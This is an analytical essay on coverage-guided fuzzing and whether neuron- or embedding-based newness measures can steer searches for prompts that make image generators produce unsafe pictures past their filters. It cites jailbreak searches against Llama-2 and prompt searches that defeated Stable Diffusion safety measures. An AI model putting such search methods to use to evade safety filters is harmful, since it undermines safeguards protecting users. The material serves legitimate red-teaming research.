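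The score remains valid because each picture did land in its cell. But the fuzzer can't distinguish pictures that landed there because of the mutation from those that landed there because of noise, so it fills its corpus with unremarkable prompts. Odena and Goodfellow met the same problem with networks that behave randomly, and handled it in what they call the most naive way, by adding an input to the corpus twice if it gives different coverage twice.

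Fixing the noise removes the ambiguity, but the result then holds only for a prompt together with one particular noise pattern.

### How hard new coverage should be to get

If every test counts as new, the fuzzer keeps them all without selecting, and if almost none do, it has no guidance. Yuan and colleagues ran into both problems when they tried older measures on neural networks. Under one measure, each of 10,000 test pictures showed a new pattern. When they used another to guide their fuzzer, the fuzzer accepted no mutated pictures.

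Branch coverage falls between these extremes, but a fuzzer can keep finding bugs long after new branches have become scarce. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) found that most of the branches a fuzzer covered in 23 hours had been covered within the first 15 minutes, partly because the fuzzers started from good collections of inputs. They also cite an earlier study of random testing in which more than half the bugs were found in the last two thirds of the run, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%.

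For images, how well coverage guides the search depends on the size of the cells. If a search has a budget of 5,000 pictures and each is equally likely to fall into any of 100 cells, it will fill them all after about 520 pictures on average, and coverage will give no guidance for the other 4,480. With a million cells, the 5,000 pictures will land in about 4,990 different ones, so nearly every picture will count as new. A useful number of cells lies between these two and depends on the budget. Real pictures, however, cluster, which makes the choice harder because common cells fill almost at once while rare ones may stay empty throughout the search.

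### Reaching a fault and getting closer to one

If a faulty line never runs, it can't crash the program. This is the main reason to expect that more coverage will help find more bugs, but running the line isn't always enough to expose the fault. A line that divides by x may run correctly on a million inputs and fail only when x is zero. Böhme and colleagues add that some bugs appear only after a certain sequence of statements elsewhere in the program.

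An image model runs practically all its code for every prompt, so the argument doesn't help choose which prompts to try. A weak form of it does apply to cells, since a search can't find an unsafe picture in a cell it never reaches. But reaching a cell once is a poor test of it if the cell holds a thousand harmless beach photographs for every unsafe one. Branches have this weakness too, but a fuzzer that runs hundreds of tests a second can visit each branch thousands of times.

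Reaching a new branch can also indicate that a fuzzer is getting closer to a crash. It did in the four-byte example because the branches were nested, so every route to the crash passed through the earlier checks. Cells in a space of pictures have no such order. A picture in a new cell may be a step towards an unsafe one, or it may be another harmless picture, such as one of a different teapot.

Even with perfect guidance, the four-byte search took 10,240 runs on average, but a tester who pays for each picture may have a budget of only a few thousand. Matching the first two bytes alone takes an average of 1,024 × (1 + 2) = 3,072 runs, slightly more than a budget of 3,000 pictures would allow. If the tester made ten pictures per prompt to allow for the noise, the full search would take an average of 102,400 pictures.

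Better mutations could reduce the number of runs needed. In the example, each mutation of the right input has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. If the chance is q and the search needs n steps, the expected number of runs is n(n + 1)/(2q). A language model that rewrites a prompt might succeed far more often than a random change to a byte. With q = 1/50, four steps would take only 500 runs on average. With a small budget, the quality of the mutations may therefore matter as much as the coverage measure, provided the measure rewards the right steps.

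The only advantage image models have here is that they leave more time for measurement. AFL has to check its map in microseconds because the programs it tests may finish in a few milliseconds. If a picture takes six seconds to generate, spending a tenth of a second comparing it with earlier ones lengthens the test by less than 2%. But a measure can still be too slow if its running time grows with the number of stored examples. Yuan and colleagues tried one that compares each input with all the training data, and it was so slow on ImageNet that the fuzzer produced only 31 pictures in six hours.

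### Does more coverage mean more bugs?

Böhme and colleagues tested the link between coverage and bugs by running ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with twenty 23-hour campaigns for each combination, or about 13 years of processor time. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports. Software grouped these into 409 apparent bugs, which two engineers reduced by hand to 235. The researchers analyzed the 17 programs in which at least three fuzzers had found a bug.

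As a campaign covered more branches, it found more bugs. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.91, where 1 means that they always rise together. But both are running totals that can only go up, so a high correlation within a campaign would be likely even if coverage did little to cause the discoveries.

A harder test is whether coverage identifies the better fuzzer. Böhme and colleagues ranked ten fuzzers on each program, once by branches covered and once by bugs found. The two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.50, which for ten fuzzers corresponds to a typical difference of nearly three places. They also compared fuzzers in pairs. When the differences in coverage and in bugs found were both significant, the two measures favored different fuzzers on roughly 10–20% of programs. Someone who uses coverage because no fuzzer has found a bug can't check whether the difference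 in bugs is significant. When only the difference in coverage had to be significant, at a very strict threshold, the two measures still disagreed on 18% of programs.

*In Bugs We Trust?*, a July 2026 follow-up by Madadi, Lee and colleagues, including Böhme, attributes coverage's apparent weakness as a stand-in for bugs partly to the bug counts. The team reused the earlier data for nine of the fuzzers and 16 of the test programs, all from FuzzBench. They split the programs at random into two halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and measured how well the rankings agreed, repeating this for thousands of splits. They then repeated the study with eight fuzzers on Magma, a collection of programs into which its makers had put 138 bugs from older versions.

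| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | Agreement on FuzzBench | Agreement on Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, ranking fuzzers by the bugs they find in some programs hardly predicts their bug ranking on others. Ranking them by coverage predicts it much better, probably because a program has thousands of branches but only a few bugs, and finding a bug takes some luck. On Magma, where bugs are more plentiful, coverage has no real advantage. The number of programs also matters. When each ranking uses only one FuzzBench program, the agreement between two bug rankings is 0.07, close to chance.

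Both studies compare fuzzers that already use feedback from inside the program, most of them relatives of AFL. They test how well coverage works for grading fuzzers, and give only indirect evidence about how well it guides them. Böhme and colleagues nevertheless call coverage an excellent objective for a fuzzer, because bugs are too rare to guide the search.

Unsafe pictures may be common enough for a search to learn from them directly, without using coverage as a stand-in. OpenAI's difficult prompts got an unsafe picture past the filters slightly more than 1% of the time, so 3,000 pictures at that rate would include about thirty failures. Coverage would then be worth using only if it led the search to kinds of failure that it would otherwise miss. To check whether it does, researchers would need to count distinct faults, as Böhme and colleagues did when they reduced 341,595 reports to 235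 bugs. This would be harder with unsafe pictures, because they come with no clue to their cause like the function name in a crash report, which shows where the program failed.

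## Coverage measured inside the network

A neural network is mostly a long series of matrix multiplications. Odena and Goodfellow explain that its software contains branches, but many depend on the sizes of the matrices, which are the same for every input. If AFL tested such a program, it would find nearly all the reachable edges with its first input and discard almost every later input, including those the network got badly wrong.

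The numbers in these calculations do differ between inputs. Each artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple function to produce its activation. Many proposed definitions of coverage for neural networks use neurons, or ranges of activation, in place of branches.

### Counting active neurons

The simplest measure is neuron coverage, which a 2017 testing tool called DeepXplore introduced. For a set of tests T and a network with a set of neurons N, it is

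NC(T) = |{ n ∈ N : aₙ(x) > θ for some x in T }| / |N|,

where aₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, and θ is a threshold, often 0. This is coverage in the strict sense, with one requirement for each neuron.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, give a toy network that takes two numbers, x and y. The three neurons in its first layer compute 4x + y, −2y and y − x. With a threshold of 0, coverage of that layer grows as follows:

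| Input (x, y) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 1/3 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2/3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3/3 |

The last two inputs alone would have been enough. A fuzzer guided by this score would keep no further inputs, although it has tried only three of infinitely many.

Coverage can fill up almost as fast in larger networks. Odena and Goodfellow cite Sun and colleagues' result that 25 randomly chosen images gave close to 100% neuron coverage on a classifier of handwritten digits. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, reached 100% with two images on LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, then kept finding many images on which similar networks disagreed. But ten random images covered an average of only 30.5% across three such classifiers. Coverage fills up because each image is another chance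 to activate a neuron. If a neuron exceeds the threshold for one image in five, the chance that 25 independent images all miss it is 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%.

A higher threshold slows this down, but nobody has a principled way to choose one. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) measured coverage on two networks at four thresholds, using the same standard test images at each threshold. LeNet-1 classifies digits, and ResNet20 classifies small photographs.

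| Threshold | LeNet-1 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 61.9% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 31.0% | 99.2% |
| 0.75 | 23.8% | 14.0% |

A tester could report that these images cover nearly all of ResNet20 or hardly any of it.

K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range of activations on the training data into k equal sections and requires a test in every section. Boundary coverage requires tests that push each neuron both above and below that range. Both are harder to satisfy. On LeNet-1, the test images covered 60.2% of the sections when k was 1,000, but met only 0.87% of the boundary requirements.

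Finding those ranges requires running the training data through the network. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) ruled this out for language models. Their recordings for 8,000 queries took up 5.2 terabytes, and they estimated that those queries were equivalent to 0.0002% of the training data.

All these measures treat neurons one at a time. Counting combinations of neurons has the opposite problem, because there are so many combinations that hardly any two inputs share one. Zhou and colleagues recorded which neuron was most active in each attention layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open language model from Meta. Attention layers relate the words of a text to each other. Their 1,500 questions produced 1,500 different patterns, so a fuzzer using this measure would have kept every question.

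### How TensorFuzz decides what is new

TensorFuzz, Odena and Goodfellow's tool, uses a distance to find a middle way. It works like AFL, with activations in place of the map of edges:

1. Start with a corpus of valid inputs, and store each one's activations as a list of numbers.
2. Pick an input from the corpus, with a strong preference for recent additions.
3. Mutate it. For an image, this means adding random noise to the pixels. For a text, it means deleting, inserting or replacing one character.
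4. Run the network and record the activations of a chosen layer, often the last one or the one before it.
5. Find the closest stored list. If its distance from the new one is greater than a limit L, add the mutated input to the corpus and store its activations.
6. Check separately whether the output counts as a fault, and if so save the input as a test case.

Suppose the layer has two neurons and the corpus holds one input, with activations (0, 0). A mutated input with activations (3, 4) is √(3² + 4²) = 5 away from it. The fuzzer keeps the mutated input if L is 4 and discards it if L is 6. If L were zero, nearly every input would count as new. To save time, TensorFuzz uses an approximate search for the nearest neighbour, which may occasionally miss the closest one.

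The number of inputs that TensorFuzz keeps is a signal of newness but not coverage in the strict sense, because it depends on the order in which the inputs arrive. Suppose three inputs produce activations of 0, 3 and 6 on a single neuron, and the distance threshold L is 4. If they arrive in the order 0, 6, 3, the fuzzer keeps the first two. If 3 arrives first, the fuzzer keeps only that one, because both of the others lie within 4 of it. There is also no total to compare the count against, so it doesn't show how much remains to be covered.

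The choice of L matters a lot in practice. Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to four language models, with L ranging from 5 to 1,000 depending on the model. They started with 1,500 ordinary questions and added 500 paraphrases of them. If the paraphrases had produced new activation patterns at the same rate as the original questions, the count of distinct patterns would have risen by a third. In the attention layers of Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, the paraphrases raised the count by 31.0% and 500 jailbreaks raised it only slightly more, by 32.4%. On the much smaller OPT-125M, the paraphrases raised it by 27.6% and the jailbreaks by 84.0%. A larger L might have helped on Gemma, but a tester would need labelled examples like these to find that out.

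Odena and Goodfellow tested TensorFuzz on three kinds of fault. For the first, they trained a digit classifier with a deliberately flawed formula that could produce "not a number", the value a computer returns for calculations such as 0/0. The classifier was 98% accurate, and no image in the dataset triggered the error. In each of ten runs, TensorFuzz found an image that triggered it, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples.

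The TensorFuzz paper then compared a digit classifier with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz, limited to changing each pixel by at most 0.4, found a disagreement for about 70% of its starting images. Random search found none with the same number of mutations.

The third experiment comes closest to a search for unsafe prompts. The goal was to make a small language model trained on Shakespeare repeat words or produce any of ten forbidden words. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got the model to produce six of the forbidden words and random search got it to produce one, although both found repetitions. Each method ran only once, so some of the gap may be due to luck.

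The language model sampled its words at random, so Odena and Goodfellow reset the random number generator to the same state before every run. The same text then always gave the same continuation, which avoided the duplicate entries that TensorFuzz otherwise allows when outputs vary.

These differences are large, but the distance rule may not have caused them, because mutations build up in any fuzzer that keeps some of its inputs. Odena and Goodfellow didn't test a version that kept inputs at random, which would have shown how much it matters which inputs are kept.

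### Do higher scores go with more faults?

Early studies often found that coverage went up when they added adversarial images, which are altered on purpose to make the network give a wrong answer. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, show that the alterations may not explain the increase, because adding ordinary images can raise coverage just as much. Their initial set of 5,000 small photographs gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.5%.

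They therefore kept the size of the test sets fixed and varied the share of adversarial inputs. They tested 29 cases, covering nine combinations of network and dataset, including driving and speech models, and several ways of making the adversarial inputs. Each case had 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs. The rank correlation between neuron coverage and the adversarial share never exceeded 0.34, and it was negative in more than half the cases. For k-multisection coverage, the correlation reached 0.4, which they count as moderate, in one case. For the best of the five neuron measures, which counts only activations above the training maximum, it reached 0.4 in five cases.

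Surprise coverage, which divides surprise adequacy into buckets, did better. One version had at least a moderate correlation on five of the nine combinations. But surprise coverage is very sensitive to its upper bound. When Chen and colleagues lowered the bound to leave out the most surprising tenth of the inputs, one correlation on a digit classifier fell from 0.91 to 0.08, and one on a photograph classifier fell from 0.71 to −0.86. I would not trust a measure whose correlation can reverse when its upper bound changes.

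Adversarial images are also an unusual kind of fault, since few users will ever send one. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues used unaltered images in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (2021). They grouped the misclassified images by similarity and counted each group as one fault, then drew 60 random test sets at each of several sizes. For a 12-layer classifier of small photographs, the correlation between neuron coverage and the number of faults ranged from −0.22 to 0.22 and was never statistically significant. A measure of how varied the images were, calculated with a separate network, had a weak but consistent correlation with the number of faults, between 0.25 and 0.32.

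In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with transformers, which are newer than image classifiers and underlie current language models. The models they tested included BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They took 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and made small changes to them, such as misspellings and altered words. The model still answered some of the changed texts correctly (the noisy texts) and got others wrong (the errors). Boundary coverage in the Llama-type models rose by 21.6 percentage points when 5,000 noisy texts were added and by 22.1 when 5,000 errors were added.

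Across all models and measures, they put the extra coverage from errors at 0.32 percentage points, though they give 0.28 in one passage and the rounded figures in their table average 0.23. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so errors do seem to add some coverage beyond noise, but the amount is very small by any of the three figures.

Ren and colleagues compared sets of varied texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a few texts, and the coverage measures scored the varied sets higher in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks. This counts in favour of the measures, because a fuzzer needs varied prompts. The noisy texts count against them, because a prompt fuzzer that gained 21.6 points from misspellings and small word changes would fill its corpus with prompts altered in those ways.

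### Searches guided by neurons

A measure that is poor at grading a finished test set might still be useful for guiding a search, so running a search gives more direct evidence. Ren and colleagues started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 more by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. They counted how many of the new texts changed the model's answer.

| What guided the search | Changed answers out of 10,000 |
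|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Activations above the training maximum | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| A gain in any of the three | 2,045 |

The paper's introduction gives the benefit of guidance as 3.35%, but its abstract gives 4.56%. The counts match the abstract's figure, since the combined version found 456 more texts than the unguided one. That is a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more faults for the same number of tests. Neuron coverage alone found 15 more texts than the unguided version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

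A 29% gain would be useful, but this comparison has the same weakness as the TensorFuzz one. The unguided version mutated only the original texts, while the guided versions could also mutate texts they had already changed. A text with three altered words is more likely to confuse a model than a text with one. This might also explain why neuron coverage gained so little. If neuron coverage was nearly full at the start, the fuzzer would have kept few mutated texts to build on.

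Zhou and colleagues are more optimistic, and their work is closer to safety because the faults they study are jailbreaks of language models. Adding 500 jailbreaks to 1,500 ordinary questions raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by an average of 15.2%, compared with 3.2% for 500 paraphrases. A language model is a stack of blocks, and for each query they counted the active neurons in each block's attention layer, so a model with 12 blocks gave 12 counts. They then trained a small classifier to detect jailbreaks, using the counts from 2,500 ordinary queries and 2,500 jailbreaks.

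The detector averaged 93.61% accuracy across three models and six collections of queries. A common alternative, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, averaged less than 48%. On one model, though, the detector mislabelled as jailbreaks about 18% of the ordinary questions from a collection it hadn't been trained on.

This is good evidence that activations carry information about jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that coverage can guide a search to new ones. The detector was trained on thousands of labelled jailbreaks, and a fuzzer looking for an unknown kind of fault has no labels for it. Even if a classifier could use activations to separate pictures of weapons from landscapes perfectly, a search guided by it would find more weapons like those in the classifier's training data, and wouldn't score a prompt higher for a first step towards pictures of self-harm.

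The detector also discards the information that coverage depends on, namely which neurons were active. Suppose two queries each activate 300 of a layer's 1,000 neurons. The detector receives the number 300 both times, but neuron coverage stays at 30% if the second query activates the same neurons and rises to 60% if it activates 300 different ones. High accuracy from the counts is therefore little evidence of whether looking for newly active neurons is useful.

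The detector may be responding to a prompt's style rather than its harmful content. It worked on all three models, although two had no safety training and therefore no refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. Zhou and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks stand out in such models partly because of their unusual templates and instructions. Their test sets didn't include harmless requests written in equally odd templates, which would have helped to separate style from content.

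They did run one small search, in which coverage guidance did better than random selection. The search began with five jailbreaks for Llama-2-7B-Chat. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 wrote ten variations on each current prompt. The guided version kept the variation that added the most coverage, while the other version chose at random. Each version tried 250 prompts in all.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
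|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks, guided | 6 | 11 | 19 | 24 | 32 |
| Successful jailbreaks, random | 2 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

Both versions carried prompts forward, so this comparison avoids the weakness in the other two. But the guided version was already ahead by 6 to 2 after the first round, which must be luck because neither version had yet chosen which prompts to carry forward. If the figures are running totals, as they appear to be, the later rounds added 26 successes with guidance and 10 without. All the prompts descend from only five, so one lucky early choice could affect dozens of later ones, which makes the difference less convincing than it would be if the prompts were independent. Zhou and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. It is still the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to search for unsafe prompts this way, and repeating it with a hundred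 starting prompts would not be expensive.

### What changes with a diffusion model

None of these experiments used a diffusion model, so what follows is reasoning from how such models work. The most obvious difference is that a diffusion model runs its denoising network dozens of times for each picture, so every neuron has dozens of activations and the tester has to decide how to use them to measure coverage.

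Counting a neuron as covered if it was active at any step would make neuron coverage fill up even faster. If a neuron were active one time in five and the steps were independent, the chance that it stayed inactive through all 50 steps of generating a picture would be 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000, so a single picture would cover almost every such neuron. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring steps resemble each other. Treating each neuron at each step as a separate requirement avoids the problem, but there are then 50 times as many requirements, and each is still met as quickly as it would be in a classifier.

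The TensorFuzz rule may not distinguish an important change at one step from random noise if the tester joins the activations from all the steps into one long list. Suppose two runs of the same prompt differ by a distance of 1 at every step because of random noise. Over 50 steps, the total distance is √50, or 7.1. If a different prompt changes something important at one step, so that the distance there is 3 but still 1 at the other 49, the total is √(49 + 9), or 7.6. No choice of L will reliably separate 7.6 from 7.1 when both vary from run to run.

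Measuring at one or two well-chosen steps would probably be better. In language models, Zhou and colleagues found that jailbreaks and paraphrases differed most in coverage when the model had just finished reading the query, and that in the larger models the difference shrank as the model wrote its answer. The first denoising step may not be the right one for images, though, because the grid is still pure noise. A tester could find a good step by running some prompts repeatedly, with new noise each time, and looking for the step where different prompts are furthest apart compared with repeats of the same prompt. The repeats would also give a sensible value for L, just above the distance that noise alone usually produces.

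Noise is easier to handle here than with finished pictures. The tester can use the same 16 noise patterns for every prompt and average the activations, which cuts the random variation to about a quarter. Generating 16 complete pictures per prompt would take a lot of compute, but if a picture takes 50 steps, running a single early step 16 times takes about a third as much compute as one picture. A fuzzer could screen mutated prompts this way and generate pictures only for the ones that look new. It is an open question whether activations that early contain any useful information about an unsafe picture.

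A more serious problem with counting neurons one at a time is that it can miss new combinations of them. If a model can build an unsafe scene out of harmless parts, as Friedrich and colleagues concluded, generating one picture of a kitchen knife and another of a crowd may activate every neuron that the model would use to show a stabbing. A fuzzer guided by neuron coverage would then discard the stabbing prompt because it activates no new neurons. TensorFuzz's approach seems the better starting point because the distance between whole lists of activations can detect a new combination.

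A fair test would have three fuzzers generate the same number of pictures and compare how many distinct kinds of unsafe picture each one finds. The first would keep prompts whose activations are far from those of earlier prompts, the second would keep the same number of prompts chosen at random, and the third would keep none.

Only people with access to the model's weights could run this test. Aghababaeyan and colleagues make the same objection to neuron coverage in general. Testers outside the company have to judge newness from the pictures. A developer could record the activations of its own image generator, but those activations wouldn't show whether a filter before or after the generator would stop the picture.

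## Newness measured by distance between images

A tester who sees only the finished images can still apply the TensorFuzz rule by using an embedding of each image in place of the network's activations. If an image's embedding is far from all earlier ones, the fuzzer keeps its prompt for further mutation.

### A rule for keeping prompts

Let φ(y) be the embedding of picture y, perhaps from CLIP, and let d be a distance, such as 1 minus the cosine similarity. The fuzzer then works as follows:

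1. Generate one picture for each seed prompt and store the embeddings in a list A.
2. Pick a prompt from the corpus and mutate it.
3. Generate a picture y from the mutated prompt, with new random noise.
4. Show y to the judge, and record the prompt as a finding if the judge calls the picture unsafe.
5. Find the smallest distance d between φ(y) and any embedding in A.
6. If that distance is greater than L, add the prompt to the corpus and φ(y) to A. Otherwise discard the prompt.

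The judge checks every image, so the fuzzer reports an unsafe image even if it resembles an earlier one. The newness rule only determines which prompts the fuzzer keeps mutating.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced a similar idea in 2008 as novelty search, in which an evolving population earns its place by being different instead of by being good at a task. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) gives the usual formula, the average distance to the k nearest earlier results:

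ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ d(x, vᵢ), for i = 1 to k.

*A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) adds a result to its archive only if this average exceeds a minimum. With k = 1, this is the rule above. A larger k makes the rule less sensitive to one odd neighbour, but it can let in duplicates. For example, if k is 2 and a picture in the archive has its nearest neighbour 0.6 away, an exact copy of the picture scores (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3, which may exceed the minimum.

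Of the six properties that make branch coverage useful, this rule clearly has only speed. Comparing an embedding of 512 numbers with 5,000 stored ones takes about 2.5 million multiplications, which is trivial compared with generating a picture. Like the TensorFuzz rule, it has no fixed list of requirements and depends on the order in which results arrive. As with cells, a new picture is usually harmless and needn't be a step towards an unsafe one.

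The other two properties are that a test gives the same result every time and that new coverage is neither trivial to get nor quickly exhausted. Random noise makes both fail unless the tester takes precautions.

### An unchanged prompt that looks new

Suppose a fuzzer runs the same teapot prompt four times with new noise, then a version in which the teapot is pouring tea, and then a prompt for a beach. The distances here are invented for illustration:

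| | Teapot 1 | Teapot 2 | Teapot 3 | Teapot 4 | Pouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot 2 | 0.28 | | | | |
| Teapot 3 | 0.31 | 0.24 | | | |
| Teapot 4 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.35 | | |
| Pouring | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.29 | |
| Beach | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

If the list A starts empty and the pictures arrive in this order, the choice of L gives these results:

| L | Pictures the fuzzer keeps |
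|---|---|
| 0.2 | All six |
| 0.25 | Teapot 1, teapot 2, pouring, beach |
| 0.3 | Teapot 1, teapot 3, beach |
| 0.4 | Teapot 1, beach |
| 0.7 | Teapot 1 |

When L is 0.3, the fuzzer keeps a repeat of the unchanged prompt and discards the one small change a tester might have wanted to follow up. Teapot 2, the repeat, is further from teapot 1 than the pouring teapot is, so any L low enough to keep the pouring teapot also keeps teapot 2.

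How much the noise changes the pictures depends on the model. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with Turbo, a faster model trained to imitate it, using 100 pictures from each model for each of three prompts that both handled perfectly. In CLIP's embedding space, the larger model's pictures of a single prompt were on average 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart as Turbo's. An L just large enough to reject repeats from Turbo would therefore accept a great many from the larger model.

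Even a low false-positive rate can fill the corpus with useless prompts. Suppose a fuzzer tries 5,000 mutated prompts, of which 100 lead to a new kind of picture. If the distance measure marks as new 90% of those prompts and 10% of the other 4,900, the fuzzer keeps 90 useful prompts and 490 useless ones.

The useless prompts won't be a random selection either. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) studied the same problem in simulated robots whose behaviour varies between runs. It tested MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution in each. MAP-Elites tends to keep solutions whose behaviour varies a lot, because they have more chances to land in an empty cell. On one walking task, it did worse than a version that only tried random solutions when the researchers re-ran the solutions each version had kept (p < 0.01).

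This would probably push the search towards vague prompts. "A scene" can produce a street, a stage or a mountain, so its images are far more likely to look new than those from "a white teapot on a blue table".

### What it costs to remove the noise

If the tester can control the noise, the easiest remedy is to use the same pattern for every prompt. An unchanged prompt then produces an image at distance zero from the first, so the fuzzer discards it. But using only one pattern may miss faults that others would expose. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) describes earlier work showing that certain patches of noise are more likely to turn into particular things.

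Unsafe prompts found with fixed noise seem to carry over fairly well to other noise. *Prompting4Debugging* (2023) searched for prompts that defeated safety measures added to Stable Diffusion, holding the noise fixed for each prompt, and then re-tested the prompts it found with ten other noise patterns. Nearly all ten patterns gave unsafe pictures against two settings of one safety method, and more than seven did against two other methods. But the search had optimised these prompts to give unsafe pictures, and a prompt that a fuzzer kept only because its picture looked new might be less dependable.

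Another remedy is to average the embeddings of several pictures per prompt. If each embedding is the prompt's own average plus a random part whose mean squared length is σ², two pictures of the same prompt typically lie √(2σ²) apart, and pictures of two different prompts typically lie √(D² + 2σ²) apart, where D is the distance between the prompts' averages. Averaging m pictures for each prompt replaces 2σ² with 2σ²/m. With σ = 5 and D = 4 (also invented), the typical distance between single pictures is 7.1 for a repeated prompt and 8.1 for a changed one, which are hard to tell apart. With eight pictures per prompt, the distances are 2.5 and 4.7.

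Averaging over eight pictures per prompt means that a budget of 3,000 pictures covers only 375 prompts. It can also hide what the tester is looking for. If one of the eight is strikingly different and lies 20 units from the others, it moves the average by only 2.5, no more than noise would. The judge would still check that picture, but the fuzzer might not keep the prompt for further mutation.

Flageat and Cully found that plain averaging did surprisingly badly with their robots. Testing each solution eight times means that a round of 1,024 tests covers only 128 solutions. With the smallest budget, averaging did worse than MAP-Elites without averaging, and on two of the four tasks it was no better overall. They suggest that averaging rejects clumsy early solutions that could have led to good ones. It worked better to add solutions to the archive after one test and re-test them later, for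 instance by re-running the whole archive in every round.

A prompt fuzzer could do something similar by making a second picture only for prompts that passed the first time, though it would have to leave the first picture out of the comparison. In the example with 5,000 mutated prompts, 580 passed, so the check requires 580 more pictures. If the two results are independent, 81 of the useful prompts and 49 of the useless ones pass again, and the useful share of the corpus rises from 16% to 62%. Making eight pictures for every prompt would have required 35,000 more. In practice the gain would be smaller, since a vague prompt's pictures may well look new both times.

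*Score-Regularized Joint Sampling with Importance Weights for Flow Matching* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that generates several pictures from one prompt together and pushes them apart during generation, so that a small batch includes rarer results. This would be useful for examining a prompt that already looks suspicious, if the tester can run the model. It would make the distance rule worse, because repeats of a prompt would look less alike. The method also changes how often each result appears, so the tester has to correct for this when estimating rates. If an unsafe result normally appears 2% of the time but makes up 10% of these pictures, each one should count as 0.2 of a picture.

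*Scendi Score* (Ospanov and Jalali, 2024) splits the variation among CLIP embeddings into a part that the prompts explain and a part that comes from the model. A fuzzer could use the first part alone, which would remove much of the noise. But it would also remove surprises, such as real guns when the prompt asks for toys, because they belong to the part that the prompt doesn't explain.

### Ten billion cells

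Counting filled cells gives coverage in the strict sense, but fixed cells are an impractical alternative to distance when there are many dimensions. Dividing each of ten dimensions into ten bins gives 10¹⁰ cells. At one picture every six seconds, filling them would take 1,900 years even if no two pictures landed in the same cell. A common version of CLIP produces embeddings with 512 dimensions, and just two bins in each would give more than 10¹⁵⁴ cells.

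A tester who can generate 5,000 pictures could use only three or four dimensions, which give 1,000 or 10,000 cells. The fuzzer would then miss any difference that appears only in the dimensions the tester left out.

Using a distance avoids the grid but not the problem of many dimensions. In a 512-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the distance between two evenly scattered points averages 9.2, with a standard deviation of only 0.24. An L of 8 would keep almost every image, and an L of 10 would keep almost none. Real embeddings form clusters, which weakens this effect, but the useful range for L may still be narrow, and the tester has to find it again for each model and each embedding.

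### The embedding decides what counts as different

Suppose the fuzzer has stored a photograph of a man holding a phone. One new prompt gives nearly the same photograph, but with the man holding a gun, at a distance of 0.08. Another gives the original scene as a watercolour, at a distance of 0.25. With L = 0.15, the fuzzer keeps the watercolour and discards the gun image. The judge will still report it, but the fuzzer won't build on its prompt, even though more unsafe images are probably close by.

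These distances are also invented, and the evidence on how CLIP treats style is mixed. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) found that CLIP often confuses the artistic styles of works with similar subjects, and that its embeddings tend to group such works together. That would make the watercolour less of a distraction. But *Substance or Style* (2023) found that CLIP and similar embeddings carry style information, and that this information generalises better to unfamiliar styles than the style information in embeddings trained on images alone.

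A tester can't easily remove style from an image's embedding. *StyleComposer* (2026) took five scenes and shifted their colours in 23 ways without changing the content or layout, then regenerated each with 12 different textures. The same kind of change moved CLIP's embedding in a different direction for each scene, so there was no single "colour direction" to remove. Before choosing an embedding, a tester should measure how far apart it places pairs of pictures that differ only in an unsafe detail.

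*Seeding Diversity into AI Art* (Zammit, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2022) shows how much the choice of distance can matter. The researchers used an older kind of image generator, which refined 50 pictures over 600 steps for each of five prompts. At four points they interrupted it to run 50 generations of novelty search, which changed the codes for the pictures but not the prompts. One version measured newness by colour and another by the embedding from an image classifier.

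| What guided the search | Change in colour diversity | Change in embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | +6.3% | −11.5% |
| Embedding | −13.7% | −5.8% |

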